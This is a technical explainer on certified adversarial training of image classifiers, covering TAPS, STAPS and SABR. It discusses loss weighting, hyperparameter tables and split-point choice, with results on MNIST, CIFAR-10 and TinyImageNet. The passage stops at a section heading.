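
$$\nabla\mathcal{L}:=2\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TAPS}}+(2-2\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TAPS}}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}},\qquad w=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=0.5$, or $w=1$, this is the ordinary product rule. Only the IBP gradient remains at $w=0$, and only the TAPS gradient remains as $w$ goes to infinity. With the default $w=5$, or $\alpha=5/6$, the update points in the same direction as the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TAPS}}^{5/3}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}^{1/3}$, so lowering the TAPS loss by 1% counts five times as much as lowering the IBP loss by 1%.

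In the example network, a perfect latent attack gives a TAPS loss of 0.97, and the IBP loss is 2.58. At $w=5$, the TAPS gradient is multiplied by 4.30 and the IBP gradient by 0.32, a ratio of 13 to 1. If the attack stalls at $z=(2,0)$, the TAPS loss is only 0.20 and the ratio rises to 64 to 1, so a failed attack also weakens the interval regularization.

### Averaging before multiplying

A batch contains many images, so the losses can be multiplied image by image or averaged first. Mao and colleagues average each loss over the batch and multiply the two averages. With $f_i$ and $g_i$ for the TAPS and IBP losses of image $i$, and bars for averages over the $n$ images, the options are

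$$L_1=\bar f\,\bar g,\qquad L_2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i g_i$$

They prove that the gradients of $L_1$ and $L_2$ have the same expected value and that the gradient of $L_1$ has a variance no larger than that of $L_2$. The proof assumes that the value of a loss is independent of its gradient. Each image's gradient is then the average gradient plus noise, with variance $\sigma_f^2$ for the TAPS loss and $\sigma_g^2$ for the IBP loss. For given loss values, both options have the expected gradient $\bar g\nabla f+\bar f\nabla g$, and their variances are

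$$\mathrm{Var}(\nabla L_1)=\frac{1}{n}\big(\sigma_f^2\,\bar g^2+\sigma_g^2\,\bar f^2\big),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\nabla L_2)=\frac{1}{n}\big(\sigma_f^2\,\overline{g^2}+\sigma_g^2\,\overline{f^2}\big)$$

The claim follows because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. These formulas leave out the covariance between the two kinds of noise, but the inequality still holds with the covariance included, because the variance of a weighted sum is a convex function of the weights.

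Suppose two images have IBP losses of 0.2 and 3.0. Multiplying the losses image by image scales the two TAPS gradients by 0.2 and 3.0, while averaging the IBP losses first scales both by 1.6. Averaging lowers the mean squared multiplier from 4.52 to 2.56, which removes 43% of the variance from this term.

The independence assumption is false for cross-entropy. With two classes, the derivative of the loss with respect to $d$ is $1-e^{-\mathcal{L}}$, which grows with the loss. Images with high losses therefore tend to have large gradients, and the two expected gradients differ.

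Averaging also changes how much the network learns from each image. In the example with two images, the harder one loses almost half its multiplier, and the easier one's becomes eight times as large. The "or" also no longer applies to each image separately, because an image's own IBP loss does not set the weight of its TAPS gradient. Mao and colleagues report no experiment comparing the two options, so it is unclear how much either effect matters.

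### How much weight the attack should get

To choose $w$, Mao and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 and certified them. The last column gives the average certification time per image.

| Training loss | Standard (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 97.60 | 93.37 | 93.15 | 2.3 |
| Product, $w=0$ | 97.37 | 93.32 | 93.06 | 2.7 |
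| Product, $w=1$ | 97.86 | 93.80 | 93.36 | 4.5 |
| Product, $w=5$ | 97.94 | 94.01 | 93.62 | 6.9 |
| Product, $w=10$ | 98.25 | 94.43 | 93.02 | 15.7 |
| Product, $w=15$ * | 98.53 | 95.00 | 91.55 | 42.8 |
| Product, $w=20$ * | 98.75 | 94.33 | 82.67 | 73.7 |
| Product, $w=\infty$ * | 98.00 | 94.00 | 45.00 | 569.7 |
| TAPS alone * | 98.50 | 94.50 | 17.50 | 817.1 |

The rows with an asterisk cover only the part of the test set that the verifier finished within two days. The last row took 817 seconds per image, so it covers about 200 images, and the same calculation gives about 2,300 for $w=20$. The fall in certified accuracy is far too large to be explained by the smaller samples. The differences in standard accuracy among these rows are less certain.

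Standard accuracy rises from 97.86% at $w=1$ to 98.75% at $w=20$, while certified accuracy peaks at $w=5$ and then falls. The network trained on the TAPS loss alone, without the IBP loss, withstands attacks on 94.5% of the images, but the verifier proves robustness for only 17.5%.

Certified accuracy peaks at $w=5$, where it is only 0.26 points higher than at $w=1$ and 0.47 points higher than with IBP alone. This gain is probably real, since three repeated runs of the best setting had a standard deviation of 0.02 points.

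On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the peak moves to $w=10$.

| Training loss | Standard (%) | Certified (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 25.00 | 19.72 | 0.28 |
| Product, $w=1$ | 25.83 | 20.22 | 1.17 |
| Product, $w=5$ | 28.34 | 20.82 | 2.34 |
| Product, $w=10$ | 28.23 | 20.89 | 4.12 |
| Product, $w=20$ | 28.44 | 20.44 | 5.94 |

The gap between $w=5$ and $w=10$ is 0.07 points, too small to favour either. The results differ more clearly from those on MNIST at a weight of $w=20$, which lowers certified accuracy by less than half a point here, compared with 11 points on MNIST.

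The tuned values in *CTBENCH* show the same pattern. For TAPS training, Mao and colleagues chose a TAPS gradient weight of 8 on TinyImageNet and 5 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but only 2 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Large radii seem to need more of the interval loss, so values below the default of 5 are also worth trying at those radii.

### Selecting a network by TAPS accuracy

Certifying one TAPS network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took Mao and colleagues about 46 hours, too long to repeat for every setting and epoch. They instead select networks by TAPS accuracy, the share of inputs on which every latent attack fails. Computing it requires only the same interval bounds and attacks as the TAPS loss. The code released with the TAPS paper saves this accuracy in each run's training log.

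Shi and colleagues used IBP accuracy for the same purpose, but it is a poor measure of TAPS networks. For one such network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP certified only 24.36% of the test images, while a complete verifier certified 61.56%.

Mao and colleagues compared TAPS accuracy with the final results of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation of TAPS accuracy minus certified accuracy, in percentage points.

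| Data | Correlation with certified accuracy | Correlation with accuracy under attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.914 | 0.963 | 1.22 ± 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.28 ± 0.95 |

These correlations make TAPS accuracy look more informative than it is. Mao and colleagues give one figure per dataset, so they apparently pooled the radii. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 60% at 2/255 and 34% at 8/255, and any measure that separates these two groups will correlate strongly with certified accuracy. Within one radius, tuning often involves choosing between networks less than a percentage point apart, about the size of the standard deviations in the table. TAPS accuracy is therefore useful for eliminating bad settings, but it can't reliably rank good ones.

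It may also miss the most serious failure. If the network trained on the TAPS loss alone had a TAPS accuracy near its 94.5% accuracy under attack, that would exceed its certified accuracy by about 77 points. The small spread for MNIST suggests that the comparison included no such network. A high TAPS accuracy therefore does not show that a verifier can prove robustness.

The measure is unsound because it depends on an attack that can fail. In the example network, whether the input counts as robust depends on where the attack starts. Picking the highest of many TAPS accuracies also favours networks on which the attack happens to fail. A fair comparison should at least use the same attack strength and split point for every network, since both affect the score.

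Kaulen and colleagues tuned with a sound substitute, the certified accuracy that a fast incomplete verifier can prove. They tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP this way, but not TAPS. A sound measure can also rank networks in the wrong order. In *CTBENCH*, CROWN-IBP, used as a verifier, certified 54.57% of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 for the IBP-trained network, 50.14% for TAPS and 30.92% for STAPS. A complete verifier reversed the order, certifying 55.99%, 61.27% and 64.21% respectively.

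A reasonable compromise is to shortlist networks by TAPS accuracy and run a complete verifier on a few hundred held-out images for each. That sample is too small to detect a difference of half a percentage point reliably, but it would reveal a network that cannot be certified. RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN* can set aside a validation split for this purpose, and its automated search looks for settings that balance standard and certified accuracy.

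### Settings and training times

The tuned TAPS settings from *CTBENCH* are a better starting point than the original ones, because Mao and colleagues searched for them systematically.

| Data and radius | Epochs | $w$ | $\ell_1$ weight | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 70 | 4 | 0.000001 | 10 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 70 | 3 | 0.000002 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 160 | 5 | 0.000002 | 8 |
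| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 240 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 160 | 8 | 0.00001 | 1 |

Every attack has three restarts. The optimizer is Adam, with a learning rate of 0.0005 that is divided by five at each of two late epochs. The code clips gradients to a norm of 10 and uses batches of 256 images on MNIST and 128 elsewhere. The split point is another setting. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1, training at twice the target radius and giving the loss on unperturbed images a weight of 0.3 also helped.

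The next table gives training times in hours on a single GPU. The original runs used a Titan RTX for TinyImageNet and an RTX 3090 for the rest. The *CTBENCH* runs used an L4 for TinyImageNet and for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and an RTX 2080 Ti for the rest.

| Data and radius | TAPS, original | STAPS, original | IBP, *CTBENCH* | TAPS, *CTBENCH* | STAPS, *CTBENCH* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 12 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 11 | 6.9 |
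| MNIST, 0.3 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39 | 13 | 3.3 | 31 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.5 | 14 | 3.1 | 9.2 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 85 | 239 | 19 | 78 | 92 |

Most of the variation comes from the latent attacks. Let $T$ be the time for one ordinary training pass over a batch, $t$ the part of it spent in the bounded segment, $K$ the number of classes, and $M$ the number of attack steps including restarts. Mao and colleagues estimate the time per batch as

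$$2t+K(M+1)(T-t)$$

for TAPS, plus $(M+1)T$ for STAPS, which also attacks the input. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, $K(M+1)$ is 250, so the attacked segment's share of the time counts 250 times. TAPS attacks five ReLU layers there and STAPS only one, which explains why STAPS trains faster despite its additional attack. On TinyImageNet, the 200 classes raise the factor to 800 even with one-step attacks.

### Signs of trouble

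The first sign of mode collapse is a drop in standard accuracy towards chance level. The known cases in TAPS training came from single-estimator attacks, so the first thing to check is whether the code runs a separate attack for each wrong class.

Longer certification time is an early sign of weak interval regularization. In the MNIST experiment, raising $w$ from 5 to 10 more than doubled the average time per image but lowered certified accuracy by only 0.6 points. Certified accuracy collapsed at higher weights.

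The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy also widened, from 0.4 points at $w=5$ to 1.4 at $w=10$, 3.5 at $w=15$ and 11.7 at $w=20$. A large gap means that the verifier cannot decide many images that the attacks fail to break. Lowering $w$ is the simplest way to narrow the gap, and more verification time can allow the verifier to certify some of these images.

If accuracy is much higher on the training images than on held-out ones, the network is overfitting. Mao and colleagues often found this with published settings, and raised the $\ell_1$ weight until the two accuracies roughly matched.

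## Shrinking the input region as well: STAPS

TAPS reduces the pressure for narrow intervals only in the attacked segment. The bounded segment still propagates intervals for the whole ball, so training restricts its weights much as IBP training would. STAPS loosens this restriction by starting from a small box inside the ball, as an earlier method, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), does.

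### SABR: intervals for a small box

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, run IBP on only a small part of the ball and use an attack to choose that part. PGD searches the ball for an input $x^*$ with a high loss. SABR then moves $x^*$ inwards just far enough for a box of radius $\tau$ around it to fit inside the ball, and trains on the IBP loss of that box:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\big(x^*,\ x-(\epsilon-\tau),\ x+(\epsilon-\tau)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SABR}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}(x',y,\tau)$$

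Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}(x',y,\tau)$ is the IBP loss for a box of radius $\tau$ centred at $x'$. At $\tau=\epsilon$, the box is the whole ball, so SABR is the same as IBP. As $\tau$ approaches 0, SABR becomes PGD training.

Shrinking the box tends to narrow the intervals more than proportionally. A linear layer scales all widths by fixed weights, so halving the input widths halves the output widths. ReLU can narrow them further, because a narrow interval with a negative centre often lies entirely below zero and is reduced to a point, while a wide one reaches above zero and keeps some of its width. Müller and colleagues prove that the mean output width grows faster than the input width if, at every distance from zero, negative centres are more common than positive ones. Trained networks tend to have more negative centres. In Müller and colleagues' SABR network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255,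 64% of ReLUs were off on unperturbed images.

The position of the box matters a great deal, as the next table shows for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with $\tau=0.05\epsilon$, on the first 1,000 test images.

| Centre of the small box | Standard (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack point, clipped (SABR) | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| Attack point, not clipped | 80.0 | 61.9 |
| Point from a one-step attack | 80.8 | 58.2 |
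| Unperturbed image | 82.5 | 27.4 |
| Random point | 84.1 | 28.3 |

Without an attack, certified accuracy falls by more than half. A single attack step recovers most of the lost accuracy, and letting the box extend outside the ball does no harm here.

### Why SABR leaves room for a latent attack

Mao and colleagues argue that SABR cannot regularize all layers evenly. Intervals grow exponentially with depth however small the input box is, so any single $\tau$ tends to regularize the early layers too little and the later layers too much. Combining SABR with TAPS should spread the reduction in regularization more evenly across layers.

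Müller and colleagues measured this growth layer by layer in a SABR-trained network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The first convolution multiplied interval widths by 0.73 on average, and each of the other four by 3 to 6. The two fully connected layers multiplied them by 20 and 34. Leaving out the ReLUs, the widths grow by a factor of about 250 across the five convolutions and 670 across the two fully connected layers. If the cut comes right after a ReLU, as in the example network, a split point of 1 puts exactly these two layers in the attacked segment.

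The same measurements give less support to the claim about the early layers. The growth factor of the first convolution was 4.56 in a PGD-trained network and 0.73 in a SABR-trained one, while that of the last layer was 40 and 34, respectively. SABR evidently regularizes the early layers, but these figures don't show whether it regularizes them enough.

### The STAPS loss

For one training image, STAPS computes its loss in five steps:

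1. PGD attacks the whole network, starting from a random point of the ball, and returns $x^*$.
2. Clipping $x^*$ gives the centre $x'$ of a box with radius $\tau$.
3. IBP carries this box through the bounded segment, which gives a small latent region.
4. Within that region, PGD runs one latent attack for each wrong class. The resulting logit differences give the latent loss.
5. IBP also carries the small box through the attacked segment, which gives the SABR loss. Training multiplies the latent loss by this SABR loss, where TAPS would use the full IBP loss.

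With $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TAPS}}(x',y,\tau)$ for the TAPS loss on the small box, the product is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TAPS}}(x',y,\tau)\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}(x',y,\tau)$$

STAPS is therefore TAPS with a smaller ball and a different centre. The gradient connector and the weight $w$ work as before. CTRAIN uses one loss function for both methods, with a `propagation` setting of either "IBP" or "SABR".

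Shrinking the input region serves its purpose only if the product also uses the SABR loss. With the full IBP loss instead, the gradient would still push the early layers to narrow their intervals for the whole ball.

### The example network with a small box

The example network's input box has a radius of 0.5. Let $\tau=0.25$, and suppose the input attack finds the worst input, $x^*=(1.5,0.5)$. Clipping moves it to $x'=(1.25,0.25)$, so the small box has $x_1$ between 1 and 1.5 and $x_2$ between 0 and 0.5. IBP turns this into the latent box $[1,2]\times[0.5,1.5]$, which is a quarter the area of the TAPS box.

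A perfect latent attack ends at $z=(2,1.5)$, where $u_1=1.5$ and $u_2=0.5$, so $d=0.0$. No permitted input produces this point, because it would require $x_1=1.75$. For the SABR estimate, IBP continues through the second layer, where both neurons have an upper bound of 1.5, so the upper bound on $d$ is $2\cdot1.5+1.5-3.5=+1.0$.

On their poster, Mao and colleagues describe the choice of input region and the precision of the bounds as orthogonal, meaning that a method can change either without the other. The four estimates of $d$ fit this scheme:

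| Input region | Intervals throughout | Intervals, then a latent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ball | IBP: +2.5 | TAPS: +0.5 |
| Box with $\tau=0.25$ | SABR: +1.0 | STAPS: 0.0 |

The true worst case in this network is $-0.5$. When all attacks succeed, SABR gives $-0.5+6\tau$ and STAPS gives $-0.5+2\tau$, so the latent attack removes two thirds of SABR's overestimate at any $\tau$.

STAPS comes closest to the true value here, followed by TAPS, SABR and IBP, but only part of this order holds in general. The SABR estimate cannot exceed the IBP estimate, because a smaller box never gives looser intervals. STAPS cannot exceed SABR on the same small box, just as TAPS cannot exceed IBP. TAPS and SABR can come in either order. At $\tau=0.1$, for example, SABR gives +0.1 in this network, which is below TAPS. SABR, STAPS and TAPS can all fall below the true value.

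### Two ways to underestimate the worst case

At $\tau=0.1\epsilon$, the small box covers a tenth of the permitted range in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates, so it leaves out most of the ball. If the input attack ends too far from the worst input, the box doesn't contain that input and the later steps don't account for it.

Suppose the attack on the example network starts at $x=(0.75,-0.25)$. The gradient is zero there, so the attack doesn't move, and with $\tau=0.25$ the latent box is $[0,1]\times[0.5,1.5]$. Even a perfect latent attack on this box finds only $-2.5$, and SABR's interval bound is $-2.0$, both well below the true value of $-0.5$. The same kind of failure occurs whenever the attack starts in the half of the ball where $x_1<1$. STAPS then returns a value between $-2.5$ and $-1$, however strong the latent attack is.

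The latent attack can also fail when the small box is in the right place. In the box $[1,2]\times[0.5,1.5]$, a single step of size 0.2 from $z=(1.2,0.7)$ ends at $(1.4,0.5)$, where $d=-2.6$. With more steps, the attack would have reached $d=0.0$, as it would from almost any starting point in this box. In the larger TAPS box, the search gets stuck from half of all starting points. A well-placed small box can therefore make the latent search easier.

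With more than two classes, the estimate for some wrong classes can also be too low. SABR's attack raises the overall cross-entropy loss and returns one centre per image, so the latent attacks for all wrong classes share one small box, which may not contain the worst input for each class.

Müller and colleagues compared SABR's estimates with exact solutions for 100 MNIST images, using small networks, a radius of 0.1 and $\tau=0.1\epsilon$. SABR often underestimated the true worst case, though its errors were again smaller on average than IBP's. STAPS would underestimate it at least as often on the same boxes, since its estimate never exceeds SABR's.

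On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also lowers its estimate by multiplying the upper bound of every ambiguous ReLU by 0.8. Mao and colleagues do the same for STAPS in *CTBENCH*. The scaling can exclude values that real inputs produce. In the example network, it would lower the SABR estimate from +1.0 to +0.1.

### How the latent attack affects the later layers

Mao and colleagues tested whether the latent attack still corrects much when intervals start from a small box, using small MNIST networks trained with different methods. For each test image, they computed the difference between the IBP and TAPS bounds and between the SABR and STAPS bounds. Both methods in each pair treat the bounded segment the same way, so the difference comes from using an attack instead of intervals in the attacked segment.

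The two differences had very similar distributions, apart from their scale. The example network behaves the same way, with a difference of 2.0 for the whole ball and 1.0 for the box with $\tau=0.25$, or $4\tau$ in general. A smaller input box reduces the looseness in the later layers but doesn't remove it.

The difference is smaller in networks whose training pushed the later layers hard towards narrow intervals, because this leaves little for an attack to improve on. By this measure, SABR regularizes the later layers much more than TAPS does, and STAPS regularizes them least. This supports the motivation for STAPS, at least on these tiny networks. But the difference also grows when the latent attack fails, so it does not measure regularization alone.

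In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues trained seven-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and found that interval bounds left 1.26% of neurons ambiguous after IBP training, 1.68% after TAPS, 2.64% after STAPS and 2.82% after SABR. More ambiguous neurons usually mean weaker regularization, so STAPS appears to regularize slightly more than SABR, and is much closer to SABR than to TAPS. They tuned each method separately, however, so differences in other settings could explain the small gap between STAPS and SABR.

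### Choosing $\tau$ together with the split point

The next table compares the published settings for STAPS and the two methods it combines. The SABR ratios come from Müller and colleagues, and the other columns from Mao and colleagues.

| Data and radius | $\tau/\epsilon$, SABR | $\tau/\epsilon$, STAPS | Split point, STAPS | Split point, TAPS | $w$, STAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
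| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

On CIFAR-10, $\tau$ rises from 0.2/255 at the smaller radius to 5.6/255 at the larger one. The small box grows 28-fold while the radius grows 4-fold, which fits the other evidence that large radii need stronger regularization.

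A smaller $\tau$ and a larger attacked segment both weaken regularization, so the best value of either depends on the other. At 2/255, STAPS starts from a box a tenth as wide as the ball, attacks one ReLU layer instead of five, and uses a lower $w$. The ratio of box width to ball width matches SABR's in four of the five settings, which suggests that Mao and colleagues reused SABR's values and did not search all combinations.

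Trying every combination of ten values of $\tau$ and six split points would take 60 training runs. At 13 hours each on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they would occupy one GPU for about a month. This estimate excludes tuning $w$ and the time for certification, which took more than four days for one STAPS network.

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues shortened the search by fixing the split point at 1. They started from the published ratio and, if accuracy under attack was far above certified accuracy, raised it in steps of 0.1 until the results stopped improving consistently. The ratio is relative to the training radius. On MNIST at 0.1, that radius is twice the target, so a ratio of 0.4 gives $\tau=0.08$, twice the original value.

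Shrinking the box had a similar effect to raising $w$. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it first raised both standard and certified accuracy, then sharply lowered only certified accuracy. A practitioner who chose the ratio by standard accuracy alone would therefore make the box too small.

Accuracy on the latent adversarial examples has a similar bias if each network's score uses its own $\tau$. A smaller box contains fewer points that the network could misclassify, so the score can rise even if the network is no more robust. Computing TAPS accuracy on the whole ball avoids this bias.

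Tuning one setting at a time can still miss good combinations. Kaulen and colleagues searched all of a method's settings jointly with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next settings to try. For SABR, the search covered $\tau$, the attack's radius, step size and number of steps, and general settings such as the learning rate. They found that several interacting settings govern the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. They did not include STAPS, but a joint search is at least as relevant there because STAPS also requires choosing a split point.

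## Choosing the split point

TAPS and STAPS train a seven-layer network with six ReLU layers, so the split point can take seven values, from 0 (plain IBP) to 6 (essentially an attack on the input). Each layer adds interval error if it is bounded and attack error if it is attacked.

### What moving the cut does to the estimate

If the attack always found the highest loss, attacking more layers would lower the estimate of the worst-case loss or leave it unchanged. The box that IBP computes at a later split contains every value that the box at an earlier split can produce there, so an attack from the earlier split searches a subset of those points. If every layer were attacked, the estimate would equal the true worst-case loss.

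Real attacks get stuck, and each ReLU layer in the attacked segment adds places where the gradient vanishes or points the wrong way. The next table shows both effects in the example network, and its last column gives the average loss that a single attack with small steps finds from a random start.

| ReLU layers attacked | $d$, perfect attack | Loss, perfect attack | Mean loss, one random start |
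|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.5 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

The most precise split depends on the strength of the attack. A perfect attack on both ReLU layers finds the true worst-case loss, but an attack on both from a single random start finds less than half of that loss on average, and attacking only one layer comes closer.

The number of ReLU layers in the attacked segment does not determine whether the cut falls before or after a linear layer. If the cut comes just before the second pair of ReLUs instead of just after the first, the attacked segment still contains one ReLU layer, but the attack now searches the box $[-2,2]\times[-2,2]$, reaches $u=(2,2)$ and returns $+2.5$, the same value as IBP. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so passing intervals through it adds no slack between neurons. The slack comes from the linear layers. When adapting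 TAPS to a new network, a programmer should therefore place the cut right after a ReLU, so that the next linear layer belongs to the attacked segment.

### How interval error grows with depth and width

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures how loose intervals are by their tightness, which is the radius of the smallest box that contains a network's outputs divided by the radius that IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means the intervals are exact, and a value near 0 means they are far too wide.

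For a network of linear layers without ReLUs, both radii have simple formulas:

$$r^*=\big|W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}\big|\,\epsilon,\qquad r^{\dagger}=\big|W^{(L)}\big|\cdots\big|W^{(1)}\big|\,\epsilon,\qquad \text{tightness}=\frac{r^*}{r^{\dagger}}$$

Paths with opposite signs cancel in the exact radius $r^*$ but not in the IBP radius $r^{\dagger}$. In the example network, the tightness is 1 after the first linear layer and 0.5 after the second, where IBP's intervals are twice as wide as the true ones.

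For ReLU networks, the measure has a local version that leaves out the neurons that are off at a given input and treats the rest as linear. This version is exact for small enough perturbations. On a three-layer MNIST network, its error relative to an exact solver stayed below about 0.5% up to a perturbation radius of 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1.

At initialization, with random normal weights, the ratio of the expected radii for two linear layers depends only on the number $n$ of neurons between them:

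$$\text{tightness}(n)=\frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big)}{n\,\Gamma\big(\tfrac n2\big)}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}$$

For 500 neurons the tightness is 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Quadrupling the number of neurons halves the tightness. A ReLU between the layers raises the tightness by a factor of about $\sqrt2$, because half of the neurons are off, which leaves fewer paths.

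Depth reduces tightness more than width does. With $L$ layers and at least $n$ neurons in each hidden layer, the tightness is at most $\text{tightness}(n)^{\lfloor L/2\rfloor}$. For $n=500$, that limit is 0.003 with four layers and 0.0002 with six. Tightness is a ratio in which the scale of the weights cancels out, so the initialization of Shi and colleagues keeps intervals from exploding but doesn't make them tighter.

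These figures describe an untrained network, but TAPS begins its latent attack only after a phase of IBP training. Mao and colleagues prove that, for linear networks under fairly restrictive conditions, a small gradient step that lowers the extra IBP loss caused by the perturbation doesn't lower tightness. When they trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, IBP raised tightness to as much as 0.98 at large radii, while PGD barely changed it.

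High tightness restricts the weights severely. Two linear layers have exact intervals only if, for every pair of an input and an output, all the paths between them have the same sign. If the combined weight matrix has ten rows and ten columns and no zeros, only 19 of its 100 signs can be chosen freely, and they determine the other 81. An attack does not need this condition, so the latent loss no longer pushes the layers after the split towards it, although the IBP factor in the training loss still does.

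Mao and colleagues also trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The share of training images that IBP could certify rose up to seven layers and then fell, while tightness fell and then rose. This suggests that in deeper networks, the restrictions IBP training places on the weights outweigh the benefit of more layers. Widening the seven-layer network up to 16-fold kept raising the certifiable share, with diminishing gains. A shallow, wide bounded segment may therefore work well, although these experiments bounded the whole network and did not compare split points.

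How much tightness a network needs depends on the radius. At 2/255, on the small network that COLT used, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.80 after IBP training and 0.009 after COLT training, but COLT's certified accuracy was about nine points higher. At 8/255, the values were 0.98 and 0.057, and the IBP-trained network had the higher certified accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues found that seven-layer networks with lower tightness consistently had higher certified accuracy at small radii, while the relation was unclear at large radii. Larger attacked segments should therefore help mainly at small radii.

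### CIFAR-10 at the small radius

Mao and colleagues trained the seven-layer network at every split point for the TAPS paper. They certified each network with a complete verifier and also recorded how many images IBP alone could certify. The results for 2/255 are as follows.

| ReLU layers attacked | Standard (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) | Certified by IBP alone (%) | Gap between the two |
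|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.27 | 56.32 | 56.14 | 53.54 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 70.10 | 57.78 | 57.48 | 41.86 | 15.62 |
| 2 | 70.74 | 57.83 | 57.39 | 40.24 | 17.15 |
| 3 | 71.88 | 58.89 | 58.23 | 34.41 | 23.82 |
| 4 | 72.45 | 60.38 | 59.47 | 31.88 | 27.59 |
| 5 | 75.09 | 63.00 | 61.56 | 24.36 | 37.20 |
| 6 | 75.40 | 62.73 | 61.11 | 24.90 | 36.21 |

The last column roughly measures how loose the IBP bounds are. If the bounds were exact, IBP would certify every robust image and the gap would be zero. The measure is rough because even a loose bound can certify an image that the network classifies with a wide margin.

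Attacking five layers instead of none raises standard accuracy by 7.8 points and certified accuracy by 5.4, but the share of provably robust images that IBP can certify on its own falls from 95% to 40%. Attacking more layers therefore helps only users with a complete verifier, since plain IBP training gives the best certified accuracy in the table when IBP is the verifier.

The first attacked layer adds 1.3 points of certified accuracy, the second adds nothing, and the fourth and fifth together add 3.3. A practitioner who tried only split points of 1 and 2 would wrongly conclude that larger attacked segments don't help.

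The last row also casts some doubt on the value of the latent region. When TAPS attacks all six ReLU layers, it amounts to running one input attack per wrong class and multiplying the resulting loss by the IBP loss. Its certified accuracy is then only 0.45 points lower than with the best split, and its standard accuracy is 0.31 points higher. TAPS can therefore achieve most of its improvement over IBP at this radius without attacking intermediate values. That improvement seems to come from combining an attack with a weaker interval penalty, which MTL-IBP also does.

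### CIFAR-10 at the large radius

At 8/255 the accuracies do not rise steadily with the size of the attacked segment.

| ReLU layers attacked | Standard (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) | Certified by IBP alone (%) | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.15 | 34.63 | 34.60 | 34.26 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 49.76 | 35.29 | 35.10 | 32.92 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 47.28 | 33.54 | 33.12 | 28.94 | 4.18 |
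| 3 | 48.76 | 33.50 | 33.12 | 29.14 | 3.98 |
| 4 | 50.19 | 34.78 | 34.35 | 29.14 | 5.21 |
| 5 | 50.20 | 34.33 | 33.72 | 28.83 | 4.89 |
| 6 | 51.03 | 35.25 | 34.44 | 29.97 | 4.47 |

Certified accuracy is highest when one layer is attacked. As more layers are attacked, it drops by two points and then partly recovers. The gap never exceeds 5.2 points, compared with 37 at the small radius, so the intervals stay fairly tight wherever the network is split.

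The table's peak of 35.10%, with one attacked layer, is probably noise. Mao and colleagues repeated that training three times and got a mean certified accuracy of 34.57%, with a standard deviation of 0.46 points, about the same as the 34.60% from the single IBP run. *CTBENCH*, using three seeds per method, reports certified accuracies of 34.89 ± 0.40% for TAPS and 34.99 ± 0.28% for IBP. TAPS still had higher standard accuracy, at 49.82% against 48.74%.

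*CTBENCH* (Mao et al.) reports that earlier work ran three seeds and published only the best result, which tends to make published figures too high. If the other rows of the table come from single runs, comparing them with a best-of-three result would favour one attacked layer.

The drop at two and three attacked layers is more likely to be real. Both networks reached 33.12%, about 1.5 points, or three standard deviations, below the mean of the repeats. The results for four and six attacked layers are within one standard deviation of that mean.

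Noise is less of a concern at the small radius. At 2/255, *CTBENCH* reports standard deviations in certified accuracy of 0.09 points for TAPS and 0.68 for IBP, both far smaller than the 5.4-point rise between zero and five attacked layers.

### Why larger attacked segments fail at 8/255

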